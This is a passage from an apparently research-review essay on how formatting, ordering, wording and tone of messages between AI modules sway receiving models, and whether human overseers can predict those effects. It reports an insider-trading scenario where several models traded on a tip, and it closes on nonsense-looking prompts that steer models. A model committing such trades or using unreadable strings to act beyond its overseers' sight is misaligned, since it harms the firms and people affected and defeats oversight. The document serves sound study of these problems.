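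Since averages hide changes that cancel out, Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the altered prompts. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y|D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y|D)\big]$$

The term with the outer variance measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The other term measures how much the result for a single question changes between versions. Suppose a model sees two questions in four versions each. It answers one question correctly in all four versions and the other in only two. The variance due to difficulty is 0.0625 and the variance due to the versions is 0.125, so the versions account for two thirds of the total.

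On this measure, differences between versions accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These shares are upper limits because the team ran each version only once. They also include the effects of heavy typos and of some versions that added content, such as a persona for the model to adopt.

### Patients' messages to a medical model

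*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study of medical advice, measured the effect of rerunning the same message. It used 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions attached and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, answered each one three times in its original form and three times in each altered form. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, then read all the replies, including its own, and recorded whether each told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or get a further resource, such as a laboratory test.

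For advice on managing at home, the table gives the rates above those the team found when they reran the original messages, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

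The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for only some cases. The 1.0 figure for typos was not statistically significant. The other two kinds of advice changed less, and extra spaces had no detectable effect on whether the model recommended further resources.

The result for extra spaces is the most useful one for understanding the interpretation gap, because it is hard to think of a medical reason to respond to them. Capitals might suggest that a patient is upset, and typos that the patient is unwell or in a hurry, so a receiver could have some reason to respond to those. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the team's follow-up work found human clinicians were not affected by the same kinds of change.

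MIT News also reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. In the paper, that figure covers changes of advice in either direction, and the average shift towards managing at home was about 5 points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes of advice or the tendency towards less care.

The objection about rigid scoring largely doesn't apply to this study. A model labelled the meaning of each reply, and any random errors it made would also appear in the comparison with reruns. However, the labeller was one of the four models being tested, and all four are now old.

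In another part of the study, Gourabathina and colleagues tested diagnosis on 1,333 medical cases. Extra spaces reduced accuracy by 8.7 points when the model read the whole case at once and by 9.1 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. But seven very different changes, including swapping the patient's gender and adding exclamation marks, each lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. Part of the loss may therefore have come from something the altered cases had in common rather than from the particular edits.

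### Why formatting affects a model

Formatting can affect the receiver only through the tokens that encode it. *perturber* (2026), a software service that alters text for robustness tests, lists how some common edits affect tokens. Doubling a space shifts the positions of the tokens after it. Wrapping text at a fixed width puts newline tokens in the middle of sentences, and a word processor's curly quotation marks are different tokens from straight ones.

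However, *Broken Tokens?* showed that a different sequence of tokens does not have to produce a different answer. Romanou and colleagues used a model to turn their original and altered questions into vectors representing their meaning, and the vectors had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the role of tokens by varying only the tokenizer. The benchmark studies cannot do this because an edit that changes the tokens may also make the text less familiar.

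Familiarity is the second proposed cause. A model learns to predict text from examples, and many of them contain a question, the word "Answer", a colon and then a short answer. The model therefore has more experience of what follows in that layout than in one with an unusual separator. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that frequency in the training data explains a model's performance on rare patterns better than difficulty does. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse on valid phrasings they did not see in training. Neither finding is specifically about punctuation.

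One way to test the idea is to train a model on many formats and see whether it becomes less sensitive to format. Su and colleagues trained a small Llama model on data with randomly varied separators, and it remained as sensitive as before. They suspect the test was a poor one, because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples, where the separators appeared in the evaluation. The developers of K2-Horizon trained their models on nine combinations of JSON, XML and Markdown for describing and calling tools. They then chose Markdown as the default for presenting tools because it needed 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, but that figure doesn't measure how the models' behaviour differed between formats.

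Familiarity also fails to explain some of the results from Sclar and colleagues. LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B learned from the same data, so they should be familiar with the same formats. Yet when one model beat the other by at least two points in one format, changing the format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time. Some of the effect must depend on what each model learned from that data.

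A third approach is to look for the format inside the model. Sclar and colleagues recorded LLaMA-2-7B's final internal state just before it produced its answer, for 1,000 cases in each of ten formats. They reduced each state from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a simple classifier to identify the format. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed. This result, which doesn't depend on how answers are scored, shows that the model still carries information about punctuation and spacing when it chooses its first word. It doesn't prove that the model uses that information, but some indirect evidence suggests it does. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart when each state was reduced to two numbers also tended to have a larger spread in accuracy, with correlations of 0.42 with one solved example and 0.56 with five.

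Su and colleagues came closer to identifying a mechanism. As a model processes each token, it weights how much each earlier token contributes, a process called *attention*. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of paired entries and asked it to look one up. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character between the entries. Separating the entries with new lines instead of spaces raised the attention score of the correct entry by 25%. This suggests that a separator helps the model find where one item ends and the next begins. Telling the model in advance which separator the prompt used also raised average accuracy on other benchmarks, which fits this explanation. But the team changed only the text, not the attention directly, so the study doesn't show whether changing attention alone would change the answer.

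## Order, wording and tone

A sender can also present the same facts in a different order. Suppose the photograph shows a child as well as the dog. "The dog eats the apples. A child holds a bucket" and "A child holds a bucket. The dog eats the apples" describe the same scene, and an overseer would treat them as the same message. Reordering a recipe or a ranked list can change its meaning, but it doesn't change the meaning here.

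### How a model takes in order

Attention by itself is almost insensitive to word order. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) explains that shuffling the input would make no difference to an attention layer without the mask and the position signals that designers add. A model that lacked both could not distinguish "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog".

The position signals are known as *position encoding*. GPT-2 has a learned vector for every position and adds it to the vector of whichever token is there. If $e_i$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is the vector for the position, the model starts from

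$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

Some models include a token's position in the numbers that represent it, so the word "apples" has different numbers as the fifth token than as the eleventh. Other models use the distance between two tokens when they calculate attention.

The *causal mask* lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the sentence with the dog comes first, the model processes "bucket" with access to the dog and the apples, but processes "apples" without access to the bucket. Swapping the sentences reverses this. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that the mask alone gives a model enough information to reconstruct the order of its input.

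The mask also gives early tokens more routes to affect the result. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and to every token before it. After one layer, the third token's state is an equal mix of all three. By then half of the second token's state comes from the first token, so after two layers the third token's mix is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After three layers it is 79%, 18% and 4%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. Position encodings that weaken attention over distance favour recent tokens instead. Real models combine both tendencies, so the theory explains why position matters but doesn't predict which end of a message a given receiver will favour.

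Egressy and Stühmer removed these two sources of order. Their design numbers every item in a list from the same starting position and blocks attention between items, and they prove that the order of the list never changes its output. After training, small models with this design matched or beat ordinary ones on multiple-choice questions with the options in random order. An ordinary receiver can therefore become insensitive to the order of options without losing accuracy. But someone has to mark which parts of the input form an unordered list, and a sender's ordinary prose contains no such marks.

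### Examples, evidence and answer options

Researchers first noticed large order effects with solved examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four short reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new one to classify, and tried all 24 orders of the four. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is chance. In most of the failures, the model predicted one label far more often than the other. One order gave 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy hardly varied with order on the reviews but still varied on other tasks. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that orders that work well everywhere remain hard to find.

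Messages between modules more often contain evidence than solved examples. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models on 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with two web documents, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. All six models did better with the correct document first, and their mean accuracy was 82.5% in that order and 71.4% in the other. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of their answers. The study compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

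*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put one piece of evidence in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among nine neutral items. In four of the model set-ups, the evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first. Qwen3 showed less of this bias when it wrote out its reasoning, but some remained. A reader who assumed that a search engine had ranked the documents would have some reason to trust the first one more, but that defence is weaker for this test.

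The broadest test covers 18 models that accept text and images. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, asked each question six times with the material in different orders, and counted a flip if the six answers were not all the same. The table gives the percentage of questions with a flip:

| | Answer options | Passages of evidence | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed |
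|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 |
| Smallest Qwen3.5 | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 |

For answer options, the team counted a change only when the model chose different content, not just a different letter. More capable models changed their answers much less often, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent, did so on 13.4% of questions on average.

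Some of these flips would have happened without any reordering. When Paruchuri and colleagues sent Gemini 3.1 Pro the same medical questions six times with the evidence in a fixed order, the model still gave more than one answer to 11% of them, compared with 20% when the order varied. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 15% and 21%. Image order had a clearer effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3% for a fixed order and 10% for a varied one. The team ran this control only on the two Gemini models, so the share of flips due to order is unknown for the rest. Reordering tool descriptions had no reliable effect on any model when the request clearly pointed to one tool, and neither did reordering the solved examples before school mathematics problems.

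The team also excluded 52 of the 70 questions from one image benchmark because they referred to images by position. Reordering the images changes which one is "the second image", so a model is right to change its answer.

An overseer can't expect the receiver to report that order affected it. Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models for confidence ratings, and every model's ratings understated the risk of a flip, by 9 to 62 percentage points. They also had a Gemini model classify 126 flips on text and mathematics questions. In 58% of them, it labeled the main failure as a justification based on the content of the options or evidence. A log of such a case would contain a plausible argument about that content, with no sign that a different order would have led to a different argument. The percentage is rough because different judging models often disagreed about the labels.

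Unfamiliarity, one proposed cause of formatting effects, seems a poor explanation here. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, added reordered copies of examples to the training data, and the flip rate fell only from 13.6% to 13.1%. Penalizing the model during training for answering differently in different orders worked better. On a version with 4 billion parameters, this cut the flip rate from 10.5% to 6.8% but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

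### Candidates shown to a judging model

In some systems, one module writes several candidate answers or plans and another chooses between them. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models judge 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred in 32% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. In a subset of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed between 19 and 47. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two commercial judges ten times on each unchanged pair and found them less repeatable, with flip rates between 2.9% and 7.6%. These rates are still far below those that swapping the order produced in the small open models.

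Judges differ in which position they favour. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases in which a judge's verdict on two summaries changed with their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 such cases and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and favoured the second summary much less strongly. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, in 273 of 329 cases, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model, so a developer can't look it up once and correct for it.

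Position bias is strongest when candidates are of similar quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The bias can still do harm in these cases, because candidates can look equally good to a judge when one of them is wrong. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, each pair had a reference verdict. The judges' original verdicts matched it for 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not flip, but for only 47% to 51% of those that did, which is no better than chance.

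A small average position bias does not rule out frequent flips. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five responses, in which the response in each position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without bias. As with accuracy scores, opposite effects on different questions could cancel out in these averages.

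Order can outweigh features that auditors usually worry about more. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When the models compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one the models chose. Changing the candidates' names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the comparison, but the order of items in the scoring instructions can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's scores shift with the order in which the criteria and the possible scores are listed.

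### Rewording a message

Replacing a word with a synonym changes the tokens and usually also how probable the sentence is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that models trained to predict text should do better with probable text than with improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4 to encode sentences in a simple cipher, it got 21% of probable sentences right and 11% of improbable ones. The probability of the correct output mattered more. When decoding, GPT-4 got 51% right if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was improbable. The probable and improbable sentences were not paraphrases of each other, so the results only suggest why a rare synonym might reduce a receiving model's accuracy.

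A single word in a question can also bias a model's answer towards that word. The survey on reward modeling describes an experiment in which models were given logically equivalent questions about mathematical comparisons, worded with "more", "less" or "equal". Their answers shifted towards whichever word the question used. A sender could easily write either "Does the first box hold more?" or "Does the second box hold less?" to request the same fact.

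Wording can also change how much the receiver reasons before it answers. Prompts for modules often ask for a short answer and nothing else. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tried four wordings of such a request on 29 models and ranked the models by how much they gained from reasoning step by step. A change of wording reversed the order of 13.2% of model pairs on one set of mathematics problems and 9.3% on another. When the researchers forced a bare answer instead of requesting one, accuracy varied less between wordings in 28 of the 29 models on each set. Some wordings of the request probably led models to reason anyway.

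Larger effects appear when a message presses the receiver to accept a claim. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, first identified factual questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then sent a message insisting on a particular wrong answer and recorded whether the model adopted it. Two people each wrote six versions of this message before seeing any responses. The team ran these 12 templates and a standard version on the same 100 questions, and analysed those that each model had answered correctly beforehand. The changes are in percentage points:

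| Model | Questions analysed | Mean change in adoption from the standard wording | Range across the 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 23 | −29.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

For Llama and DeepSeek, all 12 templates were less effective than the standard wording, so testing only that wording would have made both models seem more gullible than they generally are. The numbers of questions are small, and the −4.3 for DeepSeek represents a single question. The templates are also not paraphrases. Their writers worked independently, and nobody checked that the messages were equally forceful, so the shifts of 13 to 29 points reflect differences in meaning as well as wording and can't be used to estimate the interpretation gap.

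Dutta and colleagues also varied the timing of the pressure. Qwen adopted the wrong answer 27.3 points more often when the same cues were spread over several turns than when they all came in the last one. The differences for the other two models were not statistically significant. A sender may therefore persuade some receivers more by reporting a finding in four short messages than in one.

Confidence is the aspect of tone that most clearly carries meaning. In another of the team's experiments, after the model had accepted a false claim, the researchers edited the earlier conversation and asked again. The model repeated the falsehood in 70 of 167 cases when the conversation contained confident assertions, and in 13 of 167 when it presented the same claims as unverified quotations. A careful person would also give less weight to a claim labelled as unverified, so an overseer should welcome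 this change in behaviour as a response to the message's meaning.

Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* comes closer to holding meaning fixed. It uses a published scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent for a struggling firm and receives a tip about an unannounced merger and a reminder that management disapproves of insider trading. Aithos wrote 36 versions, ran each 300 times on seven models, and recorded how often the model traded on the tip. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet never did. The other four models varied widely, three of them from 0% in some versions to between 70% and 88% in others. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest spread, at 88.7 percentage points.

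With 300 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight points between two versions. A stronger objection than chance is that some versions changed the content slightly. In the example Aithos prints, a "surprise merger announcement" becomes a major acquisition that the company will announce "tomorrow", which makes the tip more urgent. Changes of overall wording had the largest effects and were also the most likely to have altered the meaning.

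Changing only the firm's name avoids this problem. Llama traded on the tip in 43.0% of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. A new name does change the content, since any reader would notice that the message is about a different firm, so this effect would count as part of the meaning in the formula for the interpretation gap. But that would not help an overseer predict the effect, because a firm's name is no reason to break the law. So a message can have a small interpretation gap and still affect the receiver in ways that make no sense to a person.

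In both studies, the original wording produced more failures than the alternatives did on average. Aithos suggests that its rewrites may have removed cues that people can't see, or that the models had learned the behaviour from the published scenario. Selection is a simpler possible explanation, since researchers who want to demonstrate a failure tend to keep a wording that produces it.

### Style as evidence about the writer

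A model can predict text better if it infers things about the writer from style, because a lawyer's letter usually continues in legal language and a teenager's post in slang. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that the internal states of Claude models reflect traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context only implies them. Politeness and register (how formal a text is) can affect a receiving model by changing what it infers about the writer. For example, "Could you kindly check the invoice?" and "check the invoice" make the same request but suggest different writers.

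An inference of this kind went wrong in early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered entirely English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that describes a model's internal state in words, and found signs that the model had treated slight cues as evidence of the user's first language. One user who got an answer in Russian had mentioned vodka, and an overseer would probably have blamed that word. But Russian appeared in the descriptions before the point where the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The team examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared.

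Because the signs appeared before any plausible cue, the team suspected the training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Translations often keep traces of the original, such as unusual word order, and in these examples the traces helped predict the language of the response. The model seems to have learned a rule that fitted the faulty data and then applied it to people who had simply written in English. The faulty examples support this explanation, but only retraining without them could confirm it.

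How much weight such a cue deserves depends on where it occurs. If $R$ means that a text has a Russian-speaking author and $c$ is the cue, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R|c)}{P(\text{not } R|c)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(c|R)}{P(c|\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose that a missing "the" is five times as common in English from Russian speakers as in other English. If half of the prompts in the training data are translations from Russian, a prompt with a missing "the" has an 83% chance of being one of them (odds of 5 to 1). If one in a hundred users speaks Russian as a first language, a user who leaves out "the" has about a 5% chance of being a Russian speaker (odds of 5 to 99). A model that learned the 83% figure from its training data would greatly overestimate the chance that such a user speaks Russian.

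A careful person would also ask whether the inference matters for the task. Even if they were certain that the user grew up speaking Russian, they should not answer in Russian when the user chose to write in English, though they might use simpler vocabulary. Some inferences are accurate and relevant to a prediction but still improper. For example, an applicant's phrasing may reveal a social background that correlates with success in past hiring, but an employer should still ignore that background.

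Messages between modules add a further complication because the writer is a model. In the refund example, a summarizer that always writes curtly makes every customer seem curt. An approver that learned from human letters that curt requests tend to come from angry people might take the summarizer's curtness as a sign that the customer is angry. An overseer who knows that a model wrote the summary would disregard its tone. But if the summary quotes the customer, the tone of the quote is evidence about the customer, and both the approver and the overseer could reasonably use it.

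Style can also give a particular sender an advantage. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated a contest in which a model chose four finalists from ten résumés. Each of five candidates had two résumés, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the judging model. An unbiased judge would choose two of each kind on average, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the résumés with summaries they had written. The models' summaries may have been clearer, so the contest alone doesn't show that the judges were responding to a familiar style. If they were, a module that reviews the work of another copy of the same model would be too lenient, and an overseer who compared the work only on its content would not see why.

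## How human readers compare with models

People react to some of the same features of a message that models do, so the idea of an interpretation gap is only partly right in assuming that people overlook them. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, cite decades of survey research in which people's answers changed with the wording of a question, its format and the order of the options. Someone who approves refunds all day might well judge a curt summary more harshly than a polite one with the same content, and might not notice.

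Comparing human readers with models raises two separate questions: whether a person doing the receiver's job would be as sensitive as the receiver, and whether an overseer can tell from a message how the receiver will respond. The second matters more for oversight. Replacing a model with a person who was just as easily swayed would leave the overseer no better informed, while a model with strange but regular habits might be easy to predict.

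### The same altered instructions for people and models

Li and colleagues asked people and models to label short texts, and varied only the instructions. In one task the labels ran from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and in the other they were emotions. Five open models answered each version of the instructions 100 times for every text. Ten crowdworkers also labelled each text under each version, and no worker saw more than one version of a task.

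The team tried nine changes per task on both groups. They scored each change by how far it moved the distribution of answers away from the answers to the original instructions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means no difference. For people they also ran a statistical test that pooled all the texts. The table gives the range of scores across the five models, and whether the test found an effect on people at the usual 5% threshold:

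| Task | Change to the instructions | Models' scores | Detectable effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | "and" for "or" before the last label | 0.03–0.10 | No |
| Offensiveness | Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | No |
| Offensiveness | "Offensive" misspelled in the labels | 0.09–0.51 | No |
| Offensiveness | Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Offensiveness | A scale from 1 to 7 instead of labels | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |
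| Emotion | Labels in capitals | 0.04–0.20 | No |
| Emotion | Labels in a different order | 0.12–0.25 | No |
| Emotion | Misspelled labels | 0.14–0.35 | Yes |
| Emotion | A request to be careful | 0.04–0.09 | Yes |

The table omits people's scores because they are not very informative. People scored 0.31 when "or" became "and" and 0.32 when the labels ran in reverse, though these changes seem unlikely to matter equally. With only ten answers per text, chance differences between groups of workers probably account for most of the score. People's higher average (0.32, against 0.22 for the models) therefore does not necessarily mean that they were more sensitive. Their scores also varied little between changes (a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.14 for the models), which suggests that the particular change mattered less to people than to the models.

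The statistical test found an effect on people for 8 of the 18 changes. Five of the eight gave people new labels, definitions or an extra job such as rating their own confidence, so it was reasonable for their answers to change. The other three were the reversed labels, the misspelled labels and the request to be careful. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. The effect may well be smaller, but their own test found that both affected people. The request to be careful hardly changed the models' answers.

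The test could overstate or understate how much the instructions affect people. It treats all the answers as independent, but each worker labelled 20 texts, so a few unusually lenient workers in one group could look like an effect of the instructions. About one of the 18 comparisons would also pass the threshold by chance. Some workers may have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task, whereas a receiving model processes its whole input every time. This would make people seem steadier than they are.

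The groups differed most clearly in their response to capital letters, which had a large effect on some models but no detectable effect on people in either task. This agrees with the MIT follow-up work on medical advice, in which clinicians did not respond to the kinds of change that had affected the models.

### Ambiguous pronouns and misleading instructions

An older comparison used Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" means the son, but if "weak" replaces "heavy", it means the man. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) altered 285 of these schemas in up to seven ways that left the right answer unchanged, such as making the people plural or adding an adverb. They measured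 how often the answer to the altered sentence matched the answer to the original.

People gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 75% to 81% for three language models of the period, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Replacing the characters with synonyms or other names changed 4% of people's answers and about 30% of the models'. Making the sentence passive or adding a clause affected people most, and each changed about 9% of their answers. Both changes make a sentence harder to follow, so their effect is easier to understand than that of a new name.

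The figures for people are majority votes among three workers, which hides some disagreement. All three agreed on only 78% to 83% of the sentences, depending on the alteration, so a single worker would probably have been less consistent than the majority. After further training on about 40,000 similar problems, a version of RoBERTa gave the same answer 95% of the time, slightly more often than people did. It was still weakest on passives and extra clauses, which were rare in its training problems.

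People can also read more literally than models. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues gave people and models instructions unrelated to the task. Both groups ignored the instructions and did the task well, so the earlier finding that models succeed despite irrelevant instructions doesn't show that they read differently from people. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them and the models did not. An overseer who expected the models to obey a misleading instruction, as a person would, would have been wrong. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, so current models may well behave differently.

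### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

A *nudge* is a change in how options appear that steers a choice without removing any of the options. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) tested models on a game that psychologists had already used to study people. The player chooses between baskets that contain different prizes. They can see the value of each prize but must spend points to reveal how many of each a basket contains. A good player reveals only enough to choose well.

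The 2025 preprint of this study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gives detailed results for eight models. Cherep, Maes and Singh first offered one basket as the default. People ended up with it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it had no label. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku always took it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

In another version, the game suggested a random basket at the start and revealed the count of its most common prize for free, with a line such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen a basket, people switched to it 34% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 13%.

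Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that the published version covers 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. In that version, the researchers also made some prizes cheaper to inspect than others, which they call highlighting. When the highlighted prize was not the best one to inspect, people inspected it 57% of the time, and most of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Recent reasoning models came close to human behaviour, but not consistently. Dolan reports an estimate that agents with this much reasoning would cost 30 to 100 times as much to run.

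All three nudges carry information, so these results don't measure the interpretation gap. A price cut is a reason to look at a prize, and a free look at part of a basket is useful. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was a good strategy. With the default on offer, people earned about 175 points on average and the models that always accepted it earned 179.5, out of a best possible score of about 184. Greater sensitivity to the nudge helped there, but it did harm when the suggested basket was random. With no suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. After an early suggestion, people earned 172 and no model earned more than 159.

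The study shows that people's reactions are a poor guide to how strongly a model will respond, even when a person would also respond. Net points can hide this difference, because some models earned as much as people by accepting whatever the game offered.

A later experiment separates the label from the option more cleanly. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had agents choose between products on a screen and varied which product was already selected. Without a preselected product, the agents chose each target product about half the time. Preselecting the target raised that share to 92% for agents that did not reason first and 86% for those that reasoned at length. The experiment had no human group, so it can't show how human shoppers would respond.

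### Can an overseer predict the response?

With no other information, an overseer might predict a model's response to a message by asking what a person would do, but this can mislead. In the basket game, Gemini 1.5 Flash took early suggestions much more often than people did and late ones much less often, so assuming that models are simply more suggestible would not help. Gemini 1.5 Pro turned down the default at the start of every game and then usually chose that same basket later.

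A model that behaves unlike a person may still be predictable. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99% of early suggestions. An overseer who had watched ten of its games could predict its next choice almost perfectly, but could not do nearly as well for a person who accepted 37% of suggestions. The overseer needs experience with the particular receiver, because the message alone isn't enough to predict the response.

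Li and colleagues in effect tested whether people can predict which changes will affect a model more, although they did not present it that way. Before collecting any answers, they sorted their changes into those they thought would leave people's answers alone, such as synonyms and punctuation, and those they thought would affect people, such as new labels and added definitions. They then tried the changes on five models and four tasks, the two described above plus politeness and irony. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the changes they expected to affect people moved the model's answers further on average. For Llama 3.3 70B on offensiveness, the average was 0.22 for those changes and 0.06 for the others.

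Human judgement is a useful guide to what influences models, but it was sometimes wrong. The researchers had listed label order as harmless, but it was one of the strongest influences, while emotional wording, which they had expected to matter, had relatively little effect. They study language models for a living, so an ordinary overseer might do worse.

An overseer could also use one model to learn which kinds of change are likely to disturb another. Li and colleagues ranked the changes by how much each one shifted each model's answers, then compared the rankings. For the changes they considered harmless, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.82 on the emotion task, where 1 means identical rankings, but fell as low as 0.46 on politeness. This method predicts only how far the receiver's answers will move, not which answer it will give. Sclar and colleagues found that even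 the direction of a formatting effect was close to random.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), the most direct experiment on human prediction, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence caused a later one in the text a model writes while it works through a problem. In one question, the problem is to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The participant reads the model's reasoning up to the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters". Four earlier sentences are marked, including one that restates the numbers and one that only says the model will go step by step. The participant has to pick the sentence whose removal would make the model write something different at that point, and is shown what the model wrote instead as a hint.

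The researchers could mark the answers objectively because they had removed the sentences and let the model continue. Each participant answered 50 questions, and guessing would give 25% correct. The title gives the paper's conclusion, that people take the wrong story from these texts. Readers naturally look for the sentence that logically supports the later one, but a different sentence may have affected what the model wrote next.

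An overseer who reads a message and then the receiver's reply faces much the same problem. The experiment differs from a system of modules because the model was continuing its own text, and because removing a whole sentence usually removes some meaning as well. But if people struggle to identify the influence of whole sentences, they are unlikely to do better with a comma or a change of order.

None of the studies above makes the comparison that would settle the matter for messages. In that comparison, overseers would read a message, estimate how likely each possible response is, and be scored against what the receiver does. They would then do the same for a rewrite with the same meaning. Using Etsy listings, Frey and Ethayarajh measured how much the text helps one model predict another model's choices, but an overseer is a person trying to predict a model.

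### Text that models can use and people cannot read

At the opposite extreme from a fluent message are strings that look like nonsense to a person and still make a model do something specific. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that would have the same effect as an ordinary prompt. They measured the difference in effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p^*$ is the original prompt, $p$ the replacement and $r$ a response that the model gives to the original, the divergence is

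$$d(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot|p^*)}\big[\log P(r|p^*) - \log P(r|p)\big]$$

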